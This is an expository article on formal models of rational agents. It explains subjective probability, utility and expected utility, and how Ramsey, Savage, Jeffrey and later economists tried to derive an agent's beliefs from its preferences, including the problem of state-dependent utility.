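# Beliefs and Preferences in Formal Models of Rational Agents

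## What are beliefs and preferences in a formal model of an agent?

Formal models of rational agents in philosophy, economics, logic and computer science give an agent two kinds of attitude, beliefs and preferences. An agent here is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. Its beliefs represent how it takes the world to be, and its preferences rank ways the world could go. Decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices, combines the two. For example, thinking rain fairly likely and hating getting wet together give someone a reason to carry an umbrella, though neither would alone.

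Economists and psychologists also use such models to predict behaviour, with mixed success. Philosophers mostly use them to work out how an agent's attitudes ought to fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) calls the result a minimal account of rationality because it leaves open which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable in a given situation.

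### Worlds, propositions, acts

The models start from a set of possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things might be, in as much detail as the model allows. For example, a walker is deciding whether to bring an umbrella. If the model tracks only the weather and the umbrella, it contains four worlds: rain with the umbrella, rain without it, dry weather with it, and dry weather without it. If the model also tracks whether she catches a cold, it contains eight.

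A proposition is the set of possible worlds in which a given sentence is true. In the four-world model, "it rains" is a set of two worlds, and "it rains and she has the umbrella" contains only the one world that is in both the "it rains" set and the "she has the umbrella" set. A proposition is true if it contains the actual world.

Decision theorists sort some of these propositions into three groups. States are features of the world outside the agent's control that affect how things turn out, such as the weather. Acts are things the agent can do. Outcomes are the things the agent cares about for their own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* requires that each possible world contain exactly one state, one act and one outcome. Our walker's case has two states, two acts and three outcomes: wet, dry but burdened, and dry with her hands free.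 The two worlds in which she carries the umbrella share an outcome because she is dry but burdened in both.

Leonard Savage, whose 1954 book remains the best-known version of the theory, kept states, acts and outcomes strictly separate. In his framework, the agent has beliefs about states and desires about outcomes, and an act is a function that assigns an outcome to every state. In 1965, Richard Jeffrey treated all three as propositions, each of which an agent can both believe and desire to some degree. On Jeffrey's approach, the walker may have an opinion about how likely she is to take the umbrella. Some critics find it odd for her to consult that opinion while she is still deciding.

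### Probability, utility and expected utility

A subjective probability is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly the agent believes a proposition. The probabilities of all the worlds add up to 1, and the probability of a proposition is the sum of the probabilities of its worlds. A walker who assigns rain a probability of 0.3 must therefore assign dry weather 0.7. The hypothesis that rational degrees of belief obey these rules is called probabilism. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes it as not especially controversial by the standards of philosophy.

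Conditional probability represents belief on a supposition. The probability of A given B is the probability that both are true, divided by the probability of B:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

Suppose the walker assigns probability 0.4 to dark clouds at breakfast and 0.24 to dark clouds followed by rain. Her probability of rain given dark clouds is then 0.24 / 0.4, or 0.6. She assigns the remaining 0.06 of her probability of rain to a clear morning followed by rain, so her probability of rain given a clear morning is 0.06 / 0.6, or 0.1.

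Utility is a number that represents how good an outcome or a world is for the agent. The classical utilitarians used the word to mean pleasure or happiness. Contemporary decision theorists usually take it to measure preference, whatever the preference is for. Someone who would rather give money to charity than spend it on lavish dinners has a higher utility for giving, however little she enjoys it.

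Let getting wet have a utility of −10 for the walker, carrying the umbrella −2, and walking dry and unburdened 0. The expected utility of an act is the average of its possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(act) = Σ P(state) × u(outcome of the act in that state)

| | Rain (0.3) | No rain (0.7) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the umbrella | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Leave it at home | −10 | 0 | −3 |

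Leaving the umbrella at home is worth 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 0 = −3. Carrying it is worth −2 whatever the weather. An agent who maximises expected utility carries the umbrella, even though she thinks it will probably stay dry.

The result depends on the relative distances between the utilities of the three outcomes, as well as their order. If getting wet were worth −5, it would still be the worst outcome, but leaving the umbrella would now be worth −1.5, so the walker should leave it. Adding 10 to every utility, or multiplying them all by 5, would not change any comparison between acts. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, found a way to fix the relative distances using gambles. The walker's −2 is four fifths of the way up from −10 to 0, which means she is indifferent between carrying the umbrella and a gamble with a 0.8 chance of a dry, free-handed walk and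 a 0.2 chance of a soaking.

The formula uses the unconditional probability of each state, which is appropriate only if the act doesn't affect how likely the state is. Carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather, but a smoker deciding whether to quit can't treat the length of her life as a state with one fixed probability. Savage would have her redescribe the states, for instance as her body's propensity to react to smoke. Jeffrey instead weights each possibility by its probability conditional on the act. The two methods usually agree, but they can differ when an act is evidence about a state without influencing it. Causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about these cases.

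Expected utility theory is the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four well-known problems with it: infinite value, incomparable goods, imprecise probabilities and risk aversion. Two of these come directly from the theory's requirement for exact numbers.

### Orders in place of numbers

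Instead of the numbers, logicians often use a preorder of possible worlds, which is a reflexive and transitive comparison such as "at least as good as". Reflexive means that every world is at least as good as itself. Transitive means that if one world is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third. The preorder is total if, for any two worlds, one is at least as good as the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) presents a basic model consisting of a set of worlds, a preference relation over them, and a record of which simple sentences are true in each world.

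A preference order is a preorder that ranks worlds by how good the agent thinks they are. A plausibility order is a preorder that ranks them by how likely or normal the agent thinks they are, and on a common definition the agent believes whatever is true in all the most plausible worlds. The walker's preference order ranks the world where she is dry with her hands free highest, the two worlds where she has an umbrella equally in the middle, and the world where she gets soaked lowest. Her plausibility order ranks both worlds with dry weather above both worlds with rain.

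A partial ranking often describes an agent's preferences more accurately than a complete one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of a person who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. A utility function has to rank one outcome above the other or make them exactly equal, but a preorder that is not total can leave them unranked.

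Orders do not record degree. The walker believes it will not rain, according to her plausibility order, and she would leave the umbrella behind if she considered only the most plausible worlds. She carried it because there was a 0.3 chance of getting wet without it, which would be five times as bad as carrying it, and neither order records those numbers. A ranking of single worlds also does not rank propositions. For example, "I would rather have a dog than a cat" does not specify how the speaker ranks worlds in which she has both. A logician has to add a rule, called a lifting, to get from a ranking of worlds to a ranking of propositions, and there are several candidates.

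### Preferences that need no beliefs, and preferences that contain them

The walker's ranking of the outcomes doesn't depend on the forecast, but her ranking of the acts does. She prefers to carry the umbrella if her probability of rain is above 0.2 and to leave it if the probability is below 0.2. On a clear morning, when her probability of rain is 0.1, leaving the umbrella is worth −1 and she goes without it. Her preference between the acts has reversed, even though she dislikes getting soaked as much as before.

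Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, state in a footnote the standard view of how an agent's desires depend on her beliefs. If a proposition is true in only one possible world, her desire for it is independent of her beliefs. If it is true in several worlds, her desire for it combines her desires for the ways it could come true, weighted by how likely she thinks each is.

The second half holds for all broader propositions, including those that nobody can choose to make true. For the walker, how bad rain is depends on how likely she thinks she is to have her umbrella if it rains. If she is 90 per cent sure she will have it, rain is worth 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−10) = −2.8. If she is only 50 per cent sure, it is worth −6. Jeffrey calls this quantity desirability, the expected utility of a proposition on the supposition that it is true. So even "I don't want it to rain", which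 sounds like a plain report of taste, depends partly on what she expects to happen if it rains.

Much confusion about the link between belief and preference comes from failing to distinguish these two kinds of preference. It is nearly a truism that preferences among acts depend on beliefs, but it is a bold claim that preferences among complete outcomes do too, and the umbrella example is no evidence for it. The two kinds are easy to confuse because we use the verb "prefer" for both. Choosing between two sweets may express little more than a liking for one of them, whereas choosing a course of study depends on what the student expects it to lead to.

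A further difficulty is that people hardly ever describe an outcome completely. Thoma's *Decision Theory* reports a test from the philosopher James Joyce, under which a description is not specific enough if it leaves out any circumstance that would make the agent like the outcome better. "I drink lemonade this weekend" fails, because lemonade is better in hot weather. "Wet" in the umbrella table also fails if the walker minds a soaking more when a cold follows. Her −10 is then an average over catching a cold and not catching one, weighted by how likely she thinks a cold is. Descriptions that passed the test would make decision tables too large to use, so real agents work with coarser descriptions, as Joyce accepts. A preference wholly free of belief is therefore an idealisation, though the theory cannot easily do without it.

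### The Humean view

Most of this machinery fits a view of the mind that goes back to the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, on which belief and desire are distinct kinds of state. *A Treatise of Humean Nature* (Sinhababu 2008) takes Hume's phrase "distinct existences" to mean that having one does not imply having the other. Two people can share every belief and act differently because they want different things, or share every desire and act differently because they disagree about the facts. The American philosopher David Lewis later defended Hume's claim about motivation. As Lewis (1999) puts it in *Desire as belief*, we are "moved entirely by desire", and our beliefs determine only which actions will serve it.

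Some Humeans describe the difference between beliefs and desires as one of direction of fit. A belief that does not match the world is mistaken, but a desire that does not match the world may have nothing wrong with it, and the agent has a reason to change the world to match it.

A model with separate functions for probability and utility resembles Hume's view that beliefs and desires are distinct mental states. This resemblance is weak support for Hume's view, because the mathematics does not determine what kind of mental state either function describes.

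### Four questions about the link

The question of how belief and preference are connected includes at least four questions, and an answer to one may not apply to the others.

We can sometimes infer an agent's beliefs from her preferences. An observer who knows the walker's utilities and sees her take the umbrella can infer that she gives rain a probability of at least 0.2, provided that she maximises expected utility. Similarly, if she strictly prefers a bet that pays a prize on heads to one that pays the same prize on tails, she presumably thinks heads more likely. Representation theorems turn such inferences into a general method by proving that certain numbers or orders describe any preferences that meet stated conditions.

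Preferences can measure beliefs without defining them, just as the length of a column of mercury measures temperature although temperature is not a length. Savage, however, defined "more likely than" in terms of preferences between bets. A person who is indifferent between all outcomes is an awkward case for this definition. She has no preferences between bets, yet it seems she could still think rain more likely than snow. Others would instead define preferences in terms of beliefs. *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference* (1995) raises the possibility that desire is a belief about what would be good.

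A third possibility is that the two are separate, but rationality requires them to stand in a certain relation. People can violate a rational requirement, and often do, whereas they can't violate a definition. If the walker has the probabilities and utilities in the table but still prefers to leave the umbrella at home, she has all the attitudes in question but has combined them badly. *Desire Expectation Invariance* treats the dispute about desire and goodness as a dispute about whether rationality requires a particular relation between how much an agent desires something and what she believes about its value.

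Finally, beliefs and preferences may change each other over time. The clear morning changed the walker's probability for rain, and this changed her preference between her acts. It is much less obvious whether learning a fact can also change how she ranks complete outcomes. Preferences can also influence beliefs in a familiar way, as when a walker who hates carrying umbrellas talks herself into expecting sunshine. The standard rule for learning does not allow for this, because it replaces her old probabilities with her probabilities conditional on what she has learned, regardless of how much she dislikes umbrellas.

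## How can an agent's probabilities be derived from its preferences?

An observer who knows the walker's utilities can infer something about her probability of rain from her choice about the umbrella, but usually the observer doesn't know her utilities either. She might take an umbrella because she expects rain, even if she doesn't much mind it, or because she hates getting wet, even if she thinks rain is unlikely. A single choice therefore gives the observer one inequality with two unknowns, her probabilities and her utilities. Ramsey and Savage found that a large enough collection of preferences can determine both, if the preferences meet certain conditions. Both men also assumed something about utility that no choice can confirm, and decision theorists still disagree about how to deal with this.

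### Reading a belief off a bet

The oldest way to measure a belief is to offer a bet. *On rereading Savage* (2021) gives the example of John, who assigns Donald Trump's re-election a probability of 0.25 and can buy a ticket that pays $100 if it happens. John should pay up to $25 for the ticket. An observer who finds the highest price he will pay can divide it by $100 to recover his probability of 0.25.

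The division works only if each additional dollar is worth the same to John. Suppose instead that his utility for a sum of money is its square root. The ticket then has an expected utility of 0.25 × √100 = 2.5, the same as $6.25 in cash, so he would prefer any larger sum to the ticket. An observer who divided $6.25 by $100 would infer that John's probability is 0.0625, when it is actually 0.25.

Ramsey (1926), in *Truth and Probability*, thought the betting method fundamentally sound but inexact, partly for this reason. He also worried that some people enjoy gambling and some dislike it, and that the offer of a bet may itself change a person's opinion. Small stakes reduce the trouble with money, but then people don't bother to think about the bet.

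Ramsey still wanted to measure belief through action. The obvious alternative was to measure a feeling of conviction, and he rejected it because the beliefs we hold most strongly often come with practically no feeling at all. He imagined himself at a crossroads, fairly sure which road to take, when he sees someone across the fields whom he could ask. The surer he is, the shorter the detour he will make. Let f(d) be the cost of the longest detour he would accept, r the value of arriving at the right place and w the value of arriving at the wrong one. His degree of belief that he is on the right road is then

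p = 1 − f(d) / (r − w)

If the right destination is worth 10 more to him than the wrong one, and the longest detour he would accept lowers his utility by 2, his degree of belief is 0.8. But the formula contains utilities, which an observer doesn't know. Ramsey solved this by finding one belief whose strength he could establish without knowing any utilities, and using it to measure everything else.

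### Ramsey's coin

Ramsey began with what he called an ethically neutral proposition. A proposition is ethically neutral if two possible worlds that differ only in whether it is true are always equally good for the agent. For most people, "this coin lands heads" is plausibly ethically neutral.

Suppose the walker prefers a dry walk to a soaking. Ramsey would offer her two gambles on a coin toss. The first gives her the dry walk on heads and the soaking on tails, and the second swaps the two. If she thought one side more likely, she would prefer the gamble that gives her the dry walk on that side. So if she is indifferent between the gambles, her degree of belief in heads must be one half.

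The coin now serves as a ruler for utility. Take any four worlds α, β, γ and δ, and suppose she is indifferent between "α if heads, δ if tails" and "β if heads, γ if tails". Heads and tails each have probability one half, so

½u(α) + ½u(δ) = ½u(β) + ½u(γ)

and therefore u(α) − u(β) = u(γ) − u(δ). MacBride and Marion (2023), in *Notes to Frank Ramsey*, set out this algebra. Her indifference shows that the step from β to α is as large as the step from δ to γ. If the observer puts a dry walk at 0 and a soaking at −10, whatever she finds exactly as good as a coin toss between them belongs at −5. A toss between that outcome and the dry walk locates −2.5. Repeated halving can place any outcome as precisely as the observer likes.

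With utilities in hand, Ramsey could measure her other beliefs, including those about propositions she cares about. If she is indifferent between α for certain and a gamble that gives β if p is true and γ if it is false, then

degree of belief in p = (u(α) − u(γ)) / (u(β) − u(γ))

Suppose the walker owns a heavy golf umbrella, and carrying it has a utility of −3. She is indifferent between carrying it and going without any umbrella, which means a soaking (−10) if it rains and a dry walk (0) if it doesn't. Her degree of belief in rain is therefore (−3 − 0) / (−10 − 0), or 0.3. Swapping the utilities of the soaking and the dry walk gives her degree of belief in dry weather, (−3 + 10) / (0 + 10), or 0.7.

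The two numbers add up to 1, and Ramsey proved that they always do for an agent whose preferences satisfy his axioms. He also derived the multiplication rule, under which the degree of belief in "p and q" equals the degree of belief in p times the degree of belief in q given p. By belief in q given p he meant the odds at which a person would now bet on q, with the bet off if p is false. He distinguished this from how strongly she would believe q after learning p, since learning p might, for psychological reasons, change her whole system of beliefs.

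Ramsey left his theory as a sketch. He wrote that finishing it would be like "working out to seven places of decimals a result only valid to two". The theory assumes that people act in whatever way they think most likely to get them what they want. He admitted that psychologists had abandoned this idea, but he thought it was close enough to the truth to be useful, like Newtonian mechanics.

### Savage's axioms

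Savage did without the ethically neutral coin. His agent has preferences over acts, and an act can be any function from states to outcomes, however strange. He called a set of states an event, so "it rains" is an event made up of all the states in which it rains. An event is null if the agent never cares what she would get if it happened. Savage laid down seven axioms, which he called postulates:

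- P1. The agent's preferences over acts form a total preorder.
- P2. If two acts have the same outcomes whenever some event fails to happen, her preference between them doesn't depend on what those shared outcomes are. Savage called this the sure-thing principle.
- P3. If she prefers one outcome to another, she also prefers to receive it in place of the other in any event that is not null, with the rest of the act unchanged.
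- P4. If she would rather win a prize on A than on B, she would rather win any other prize on A than on B as well.
- P5. She is not indifferent between all outcomes.
- P6. If she prefers one act to another, then for any outcome she can divide the states into finitely many events, each so minor that substituting that outcome on any one of them, in either act, leaves her preference as it was.
- P7. If she likes an act at least as much as every outcome that a second act could produce, she likes it at least as much as the second act. The same holds in reverse, and on the supposition that a particular event happens.

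P5 excludes an agent who is indifferent between all outcomes, because bets could not reveal that agent's beliefs. P7 matters only for acts with infinitely many possible outcomes. Most of the later debate is about P3 and P4, because they require the agent's tastes to stay the same whatever the facts are.

Savage knew that ordinary tastes vary in this way. He gives the example of a woman who must buy either a bathing suit or a tennis racquet before a picnic whose location she doesn't know. She prefers the suit if there is water nearby and the racquet if there is a court, so her preference between the two purchases changes with the state. Savage's answer was that she had described the outcomes too coarsely. She really cares about outcomes such as a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a beach fiddling with a racquet while her friends swim.

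### From "more probable" to a number

On Savage's definition, an agent who prefers $100 to nothing considers A more probable than B if she would rather have an act that pays $100 if A happens and nothing otherwise than one that pays $100 if B happens and nothing otherwise. His postulate P4 guarantees that the answer would be the same for any other pair of outcomes of which she prefers one, such as $5 and nothing or a holiday and nothing, so the definition gives a single relation.

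Turning comparisons into numerical probabilities requires a supply of events to compare with. If the walker doesn't care which of 100 numbered lottery tickets carries a prize, then by Savage's definition she considers all the numbers equally probable. Suppose she would rather receive $100 if it rains than if the winning number is 29 or lower, but prefers the lottery when the cutoff is 31. Her probability of rain is then between 0.29 and 0.31, and a lottery with more tickets would narrow the range. The observer doesn't need to know what $100 is worth to her, because the prize is the same in every bet. The theory contains no lottery, but P6 serves the same purpose by requiring that the agent can always divide the states into finer events. There must therefore be infinitely many states.

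*Context-Dependent Utilities* (Gaifman and Liu, 2015) derives utilities after probabilities. It assigns a utility of 1 to a good outcome and 0 to a bad one. For any act the agent ranks between them, there is some event for which the agent is indifferent between the act and a bet that pays the good outcome if the event happens and the bad one if it doesn't. The act's utility is the probability of that event. For the walker, if the good outcome is a dry, free-handed walk and the bad one is a soaking, carrying the golf umbrella has a utility of 0.7.

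Savage proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy his axioms, there is a probability function and a utility function such that she prefers one act to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. He also proved that the probability function is unique, and that the utility function is unique except for the choice of a zero and a unit. So it seems that an observer who knew all her preferences could deduce her beliefs.

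This requires an enormous set of preferences, some of them peculiar. To construct utilities for all outcomes, Savage tacitly assumed that for every outcome there is a constant act, one that produces it in every state. Gaifman and Liu illustrate the problem with Savage's best-known example, in which a man finishing an omelette has five good eggs in the bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. One outcome is a good six-egg omelette, so some act would have to produce one even when the sixth egg is rotten. They prove that two constant acts are enough for any problem with finitely many events, acts and outcomes, which at least partly resolves this difficulty. Elliott (2021) raises a more general objection in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, arguing that a person's choices fall far short of determining her beliefs and desires, and that the theorems seem to show otherwise only because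 of the way Ramsey and Savage represent choices.

In 1963 Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann published a much simpler way to reach Savage's conclusion. They let the outcome of an act be a lottery with known odds. For example, an agent might bet on a horse race in which the prize is a spin of a roulette wheel. Because the wheel's odds are given, the agent's utilities can be derived from its preferences among spins. Its probabilities for the horses can then be derived from its preferences among bets on the race. The proof is shorter than Savage's and allows a finite number of states, but the theory takes some probabilities as given, whereas Savage derived all of them from preferences.

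### Two sets of probabilities for the same choices

All these constructions assume that an outcome is worth the same in every state. When the walker compared $100 if it rains with $100 if a certain lottery number is drawn, we could infer her beliefs only because $100 was worth as much to her in the rain as in dry weather.

Suppose there are two states, and an agent's preferences fit probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 together with a utility function u. They also fit probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, if every outcome has a utility of 2.5u in state 1 and 0.625u in state 2:

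| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities, same utility | 0.5 × u = 0.5u | 0.5 × u = 0.5u |
| Unequal probabilities, different utilities | 0.2 × 2.5u = 0.5u | 0.8 × 0.625u = 0.5u |

Expected utility is probability times utility, summed over the states. These products are the same in both rows, so each act has the same expected utility in both, and the agent makes the same choices. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) generalizes this. Savage's method assigns each state a probability p. Any other probabilities q that are above zero in every state give the same expected utilities if the utilities in each state are multiplied by p/q.

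Savage's uniqueness proof does not help to choose between the two descriptions, because it assumes that utility does not depend on the state. The economist Edi Karni, whom Baccelli quotes, describes the uniqueness as "predicated on the convention that the utility function be state-independent". Savage's axioms do not help either, because they are conditions on preferences, and the two descriptions share the same preferences, so both satisfy every axiom.

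Ramsey's coin has the same weakness. Someone who believes heads to degree 1/3 and tails to degree 2/3, but for whom every prize is worth half as much on tails, will be indifferent to swapping the prizes, just like someone who thinks heads and tails equally likely. Ramsey excluded this case by stipulating that the proposition be ethically neutral. Baccelli objects that the method depends entirely on this stipulation, since nothing in the agent's behaviour could show that it holds.

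### Mr Smith and his wife

Robert Aumann described the difficulty in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, which the economist Jacques Drèze published in 1987 as an appendix to one of his own papers. In Aumann's example, Mr Smith's gravely ill wife faces an operation that will either cure or kill her. An observer offers Mr Smith bets on the result to find out how likely he thinks she is to survive. But his choices may not reveal this, because money may have a different value to him if she dies.

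Baccelli (2017), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, considers four ways in which Mr Smith's utility for money might change. In one, he would become cautious if his wife died. He gives her survival and death a probability of 0.5 each, and a sum of money is worth its face value to him if she lives but only its square root if she dies. He is offered a choice between two bets with a $100 prize. One pays if she dies, and the other pays if she lives and a spinner stops on a marked fifth of its dial. He prefers the spinner bet, although it has only a 0.1 chance of paying, because its expected utility is 0.1 × 100 = 10 and that of the bet on her death is 0.5 × √100 = 5. With a $9 prize he prefers the bet on her death, because its expected utility is 0.5 × √9 = 1.5 and that of the spinner bet is 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. His preference between the bets depends on the size of the prize, so it violates P4, and Savage's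 definition of "more probable" gives contradictory answers.

In another version, grief at his wife's death would turn Mr Smith into an ascetic who would rather not have money. He then violates P3 by preferring a bet on something impossible to a bet on her death. He prefers the impossible bet because it never pays out, whereas the bet on her death would pay him just when he didn't want the money.

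In both of these cases Mr Smith breaks one of the axioms, so the observer can see that something is wrong, but the method can also go wrong without this warning when he breaks none. Suppose he thinks his wife is equally likely to survive or die, but would be downhearted if she died, so that each dollar would then be worth half as much to him. Multiplying probability by value gives 0.5 for a dollar if she lives and 0.25 for a dollar if she dies. Savage's method attributes the whole difference to belief, and so gives her a 2/3 chance of survival. If he would instead be so devastated that money would mean nothing to him, the method treats her death as a null event, with probability zero. Mrs Smith might want her husband's honest estimate before agreeing to the operation, and she would get the wrong one from his bets.

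Baccelli reports that Savage replied as he had with the bathing suit. He said that "$50" is too coarse a description of an outcome, and that Mr Smith should distinguish "$50 and the operation has succeeded" from "$50 and the operation has failed". This redescription seems to capture what Mr Smith cares about. But Savage's agent must have preferences over every function from states to outcomes, and one of these functions now gives Mr Smith $50 and a successful operation in the state where the operation fails. The rotten-egg omelette raised the same problem, but now every outcome raises it. Baccelli adds that redescription makes P3 and P4 trivial, since any apparent violation could be explained away by redescribing the agent's outcomes.

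### Risk-neutral probabilities

Traders in financial markets routinely work with probabilities that nobody needs to believe. Suppose a share costs $100 today and will be worth $120 if the economy booms and $90 if it slumps, and ignore interest. The risk-neutral probability of a boom is the number q that makes the share's average future value equal to its price:

120q + 90(1 − q) = 100, so q = 1/3

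An option to buy the share later for $105 is worth $15 in a boom and nothing in a slump, so with these probabilities its price should be $5. The trader can check this without using probabilities. She can buy half a share for $50 by borrowing $45 and spending $5 of her own money. After repaying the loan, she has $15 in a boom and nothing in a slump, just as with the option.

The investors whose trades set the share's price may nevertheless consider a boom and a slump equally likely. Perhaps an extra dollar is worth twice as much to them in a slump, when their other investments have fallen and their jobs are at risk. Multiplying probability by value then gives 0.5 × 1 for a dollar in a boom and 0.5 × 2 for a dollar in a slump. Rescaled to add up to 1, these are the risk-neutral probabilities, 1/3 and 2/3. The investors expect the share to be worth $105 on average but pay only $100 for it, because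 it does badly when they most need the money.

These numbers are enough for finance because pricing an option requires only the products. Baccelli notes that some decision theorists would give up separating belief from utility everywhere and keep only the products, which are enough to predict much of what people do. This is reasonable if the aim is prediction, but the products aren't enough for someone who wants to combine one person's beliefs with another person's values. For example, Drèze mentions the common view that a medical decision should reflect the doctor's probabilities and the patient's utilities.

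### Letting acts influence the states

Savage's agent can bet on the state but can't affect it. Influence over the state can make it harder to infer an agent's beliefs from its bets. For example, an archer who stands to win $100 by missing the target will take the bet and miss, even if he would otherwise have expected to hit it. In his 1958 doctoral dissertation, Drèze showed how such influence could also provide evidence about an agent's beliefs.

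The two descriptions in the table show how this works. Suppose the agent can take a precaution that changes the probabilities of the two states without changing what anything is worth to her in either state. By watching her choose between bets with the precaution and bets without it, an observer can put all the products of probability and utility on one scale. The products are 0.5u and 0.5u without the precaution, and 0.7u and 0.3u with it. The description with utilities of 2.5u and 0.625u can still account for her choices without the precaution. To account for her choices with it, that description would need probabilities of 0.7 / 2.5 = 0.28 and 0.3 / 0.625 = 0.48. These add up to 0.76 instead of 1, so only the description with the same utility in both states fits all her choices.

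With more states, the observer needs more variation, because there must be as many independent sets of probabilities as there are states. In effect, the agent must be able to shift the probability of every state. Drèze later showed that new information can supply some of this variation. A sailor planning to cross from Bermuda to the Azores hears that a storm is building. He may have a safe crossing, meet the storm and suffer minor damage, or meet the storm and lose his mast. A volunteer crew would make him less likely to lose the mast in a storm, but would not change the probability of the storm. Tomorrow's weather forecast will change how likely he thinks the storm is. Neither source of variation would be enough alone, but together they let an observer separate his probabilities from his utilities.

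Drèze says that the method's conditions are unlikely to hold in many, perhaps most, situations. Mr Smith, for example, can't influence his wife's operation. A medical test might help in his case, but Drèze's model takes the chances of each test result or forecast from statistics or an official source. The observer has to assume that the agent accepts those chances, which is itself an assumption about his beliefs. The observer must also assume that the agent's acts don't change the relative value of money in different states. A precaution would distort the measurement if it exhausted the agent and so left him less able to enjoy a prize in one state than in the other.

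Baccelli (2019) found that departures from expected utility can also help to identify an agent's probabilities, even if she has no influence over the states. A cautious agent, for example, may have a whole set of probability functions and judge each act by the lowest expected utility that any of them gives it. She effectively uses different probabilities for different acts, so the argument that eliminated the rival description can apply to her too. Baccelli concludes that the problem remains unsolved for agents who can't affect the state and do maximise expected utility, which most decision theorists regard as the standard of rational choice. Even the cautious agent's set of probabilities may reflect her dislike of uncertainty as well as her beliefs.

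### Adding hypothetical preferences

In a theorem that Baccelli (2017) describes, Karni and the economist David Schmeidler proposed a new kind of preference to ask for. Mr Smith has to say which lotteries he prefers over combinations such as "$50 and the operation has succeeded", with stated odds for every combination. His own opinion of the operation's chances doesn't matter, because each lottery stipulates the probability of success.

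In the ordinary bets of the downhearted Mr Smith, a dollar if his wife lives counts for twice as much as a dollar if she dies, but these bets don't show whether his beliefs or his utilities are responsible. To find out, we can ask him to imagine a lottery in which she is equally likely to live or die. Suppose he is indifferent between an extra $10 if she lives and an extra $20 if she dies. Since the odds in this lottery are even by stipulation, a dollar must be worth half as much to him if she dies. This difference in utility explains the entire two-to-one ratio in his ordinary bets, so he must think survival and death equally likely.

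The method also works for the cautious and ascetic husbands. It only partly works for the devastated husband. It can show that he ignores bets on his wife's death because he wouldn't care about the money, not because he is sure she will live. But if money would have no value to him if she died, no bet can measure how probable he thinks her death is.

Karni and Schmeidler have to assume that Mr Smith's hypothetical preferences agree with his ordinary ones about what is better within each state. A more serious problem is that nobody can observe the hypothetical preferences in what Mr Smith does. To prefer a lottery in which Mrs Smith has a 90 per cent chance of survival to one in which she has a 10 per cent chance, he would have to compare acting on one opinion about the operation with acting on a contrary opinion, but people act on the opinions they have. An observer can ask him about such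 comparisons but can't offer him the choice. Baccelli thinks any complete solution must go beyond choice in this way. If he is right, economists who accept only choices as evidence of what people want can't have a general method for discovering what people believe.

### Settling for a convention

One can also keep Savage's probabilities and accept that a convention selects them. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in 1990 that a different convention can give different probabilities, using an example about currencies that Baccelli (2019) summarises. Suppose that a dollar will buy one euro if A happens and half a euro if it doesn't. An agent is indifferent between getting $10 if A happens and getting $10 if it doesn't. If we assume that a dollar is worth the same to her in both states, her probability for A is 1/2. But the first bet pays €10 if A happens, and the second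 pays €5 if it doesn't. If we assume instead that a euro is worth the same to her in both states, and that her utility is proportional to the amount, her probability for A is 1/3. Both assumptions give valid expected-utility descriptions of the same preferences.

One response is to look for a good reason to prefer one convention to the others. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler propose axioms under which utility may vary with the event and the probabilities are not unique. They then offer an economic argument for selecting one set of probabilities as the agent's own. Relying on a convention does not make predictions of the agent's choices less accurate, since all the candidates predict the same choices, but it weakens the claim that the selected probabilities are the agent's beliefs.

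Baccelli's election example shows how badly a convention can mislead someone who needs to know an agent's actual beliefs. A local expert is sure that one candidate will win. She also thinks his victory would be such a disaster that no payment she received afterwards would matter to her, so she won't bet on it. A visitor who inferred her beliefs from her bets, on the convention that money is worth the same whoever wins, would conclude that she gives the candidate no chance. The visitor could avoid this mistake by asking her, but economists have generally preferred bets to questions because they want to be sure of finding the beliefs a person is ready to act on.

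## Can the same preferences be split into belief and desire in different ways?

Savage's theory gives an agent unique probabilities only because it assumes that an outcome is worth the same in every state and requires preferences between all functions from states to outcomes, including impossible ones. Richard Jeffrey's theory requires neither. His agent ranks propositions given what she actually believes about the world. But her preferences do not determine unique probabilities, even if she is perfectly rational and an observer knows every preference she has.

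### Preferences between propositions

Jeffrey published his theory in 1965, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied its axioms soon afterwards. In this theory, the desirability of a proposition measures how welcome the news of its truth would be. If A and B cannot both be true, the desirability of "A or B" is

V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

This is the weighted average that made rain worth −2.8 to the walker when she was 90 per cent sure of having her umbrella.

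The theory has no separate class of outcomes. Savage treated a refreshing swim with friends as an outcome, with a value of its own. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, objects that the swim's value depends on how likely the swimmer is to get cramp, and how bad a cramp is depends on how likely she is to drown. In Bolker's version of the theory, the agent can divide every proposition into more specific ones without end, so no proposition picks out a single world, and every desirability depends partly on probabilities.

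Jeffrey also avoided the artificial gambles that Ramsey and Savage needed. To rank "fine weather if this coin lands heads, rain if it lands tails", an agent has to imagine that a coin controls the weather. She can rank "fine weather or rain" using the probabilities she already gives to fine weather and to rain. Broome reports that Jeffrey considered this the theory's main advantage.

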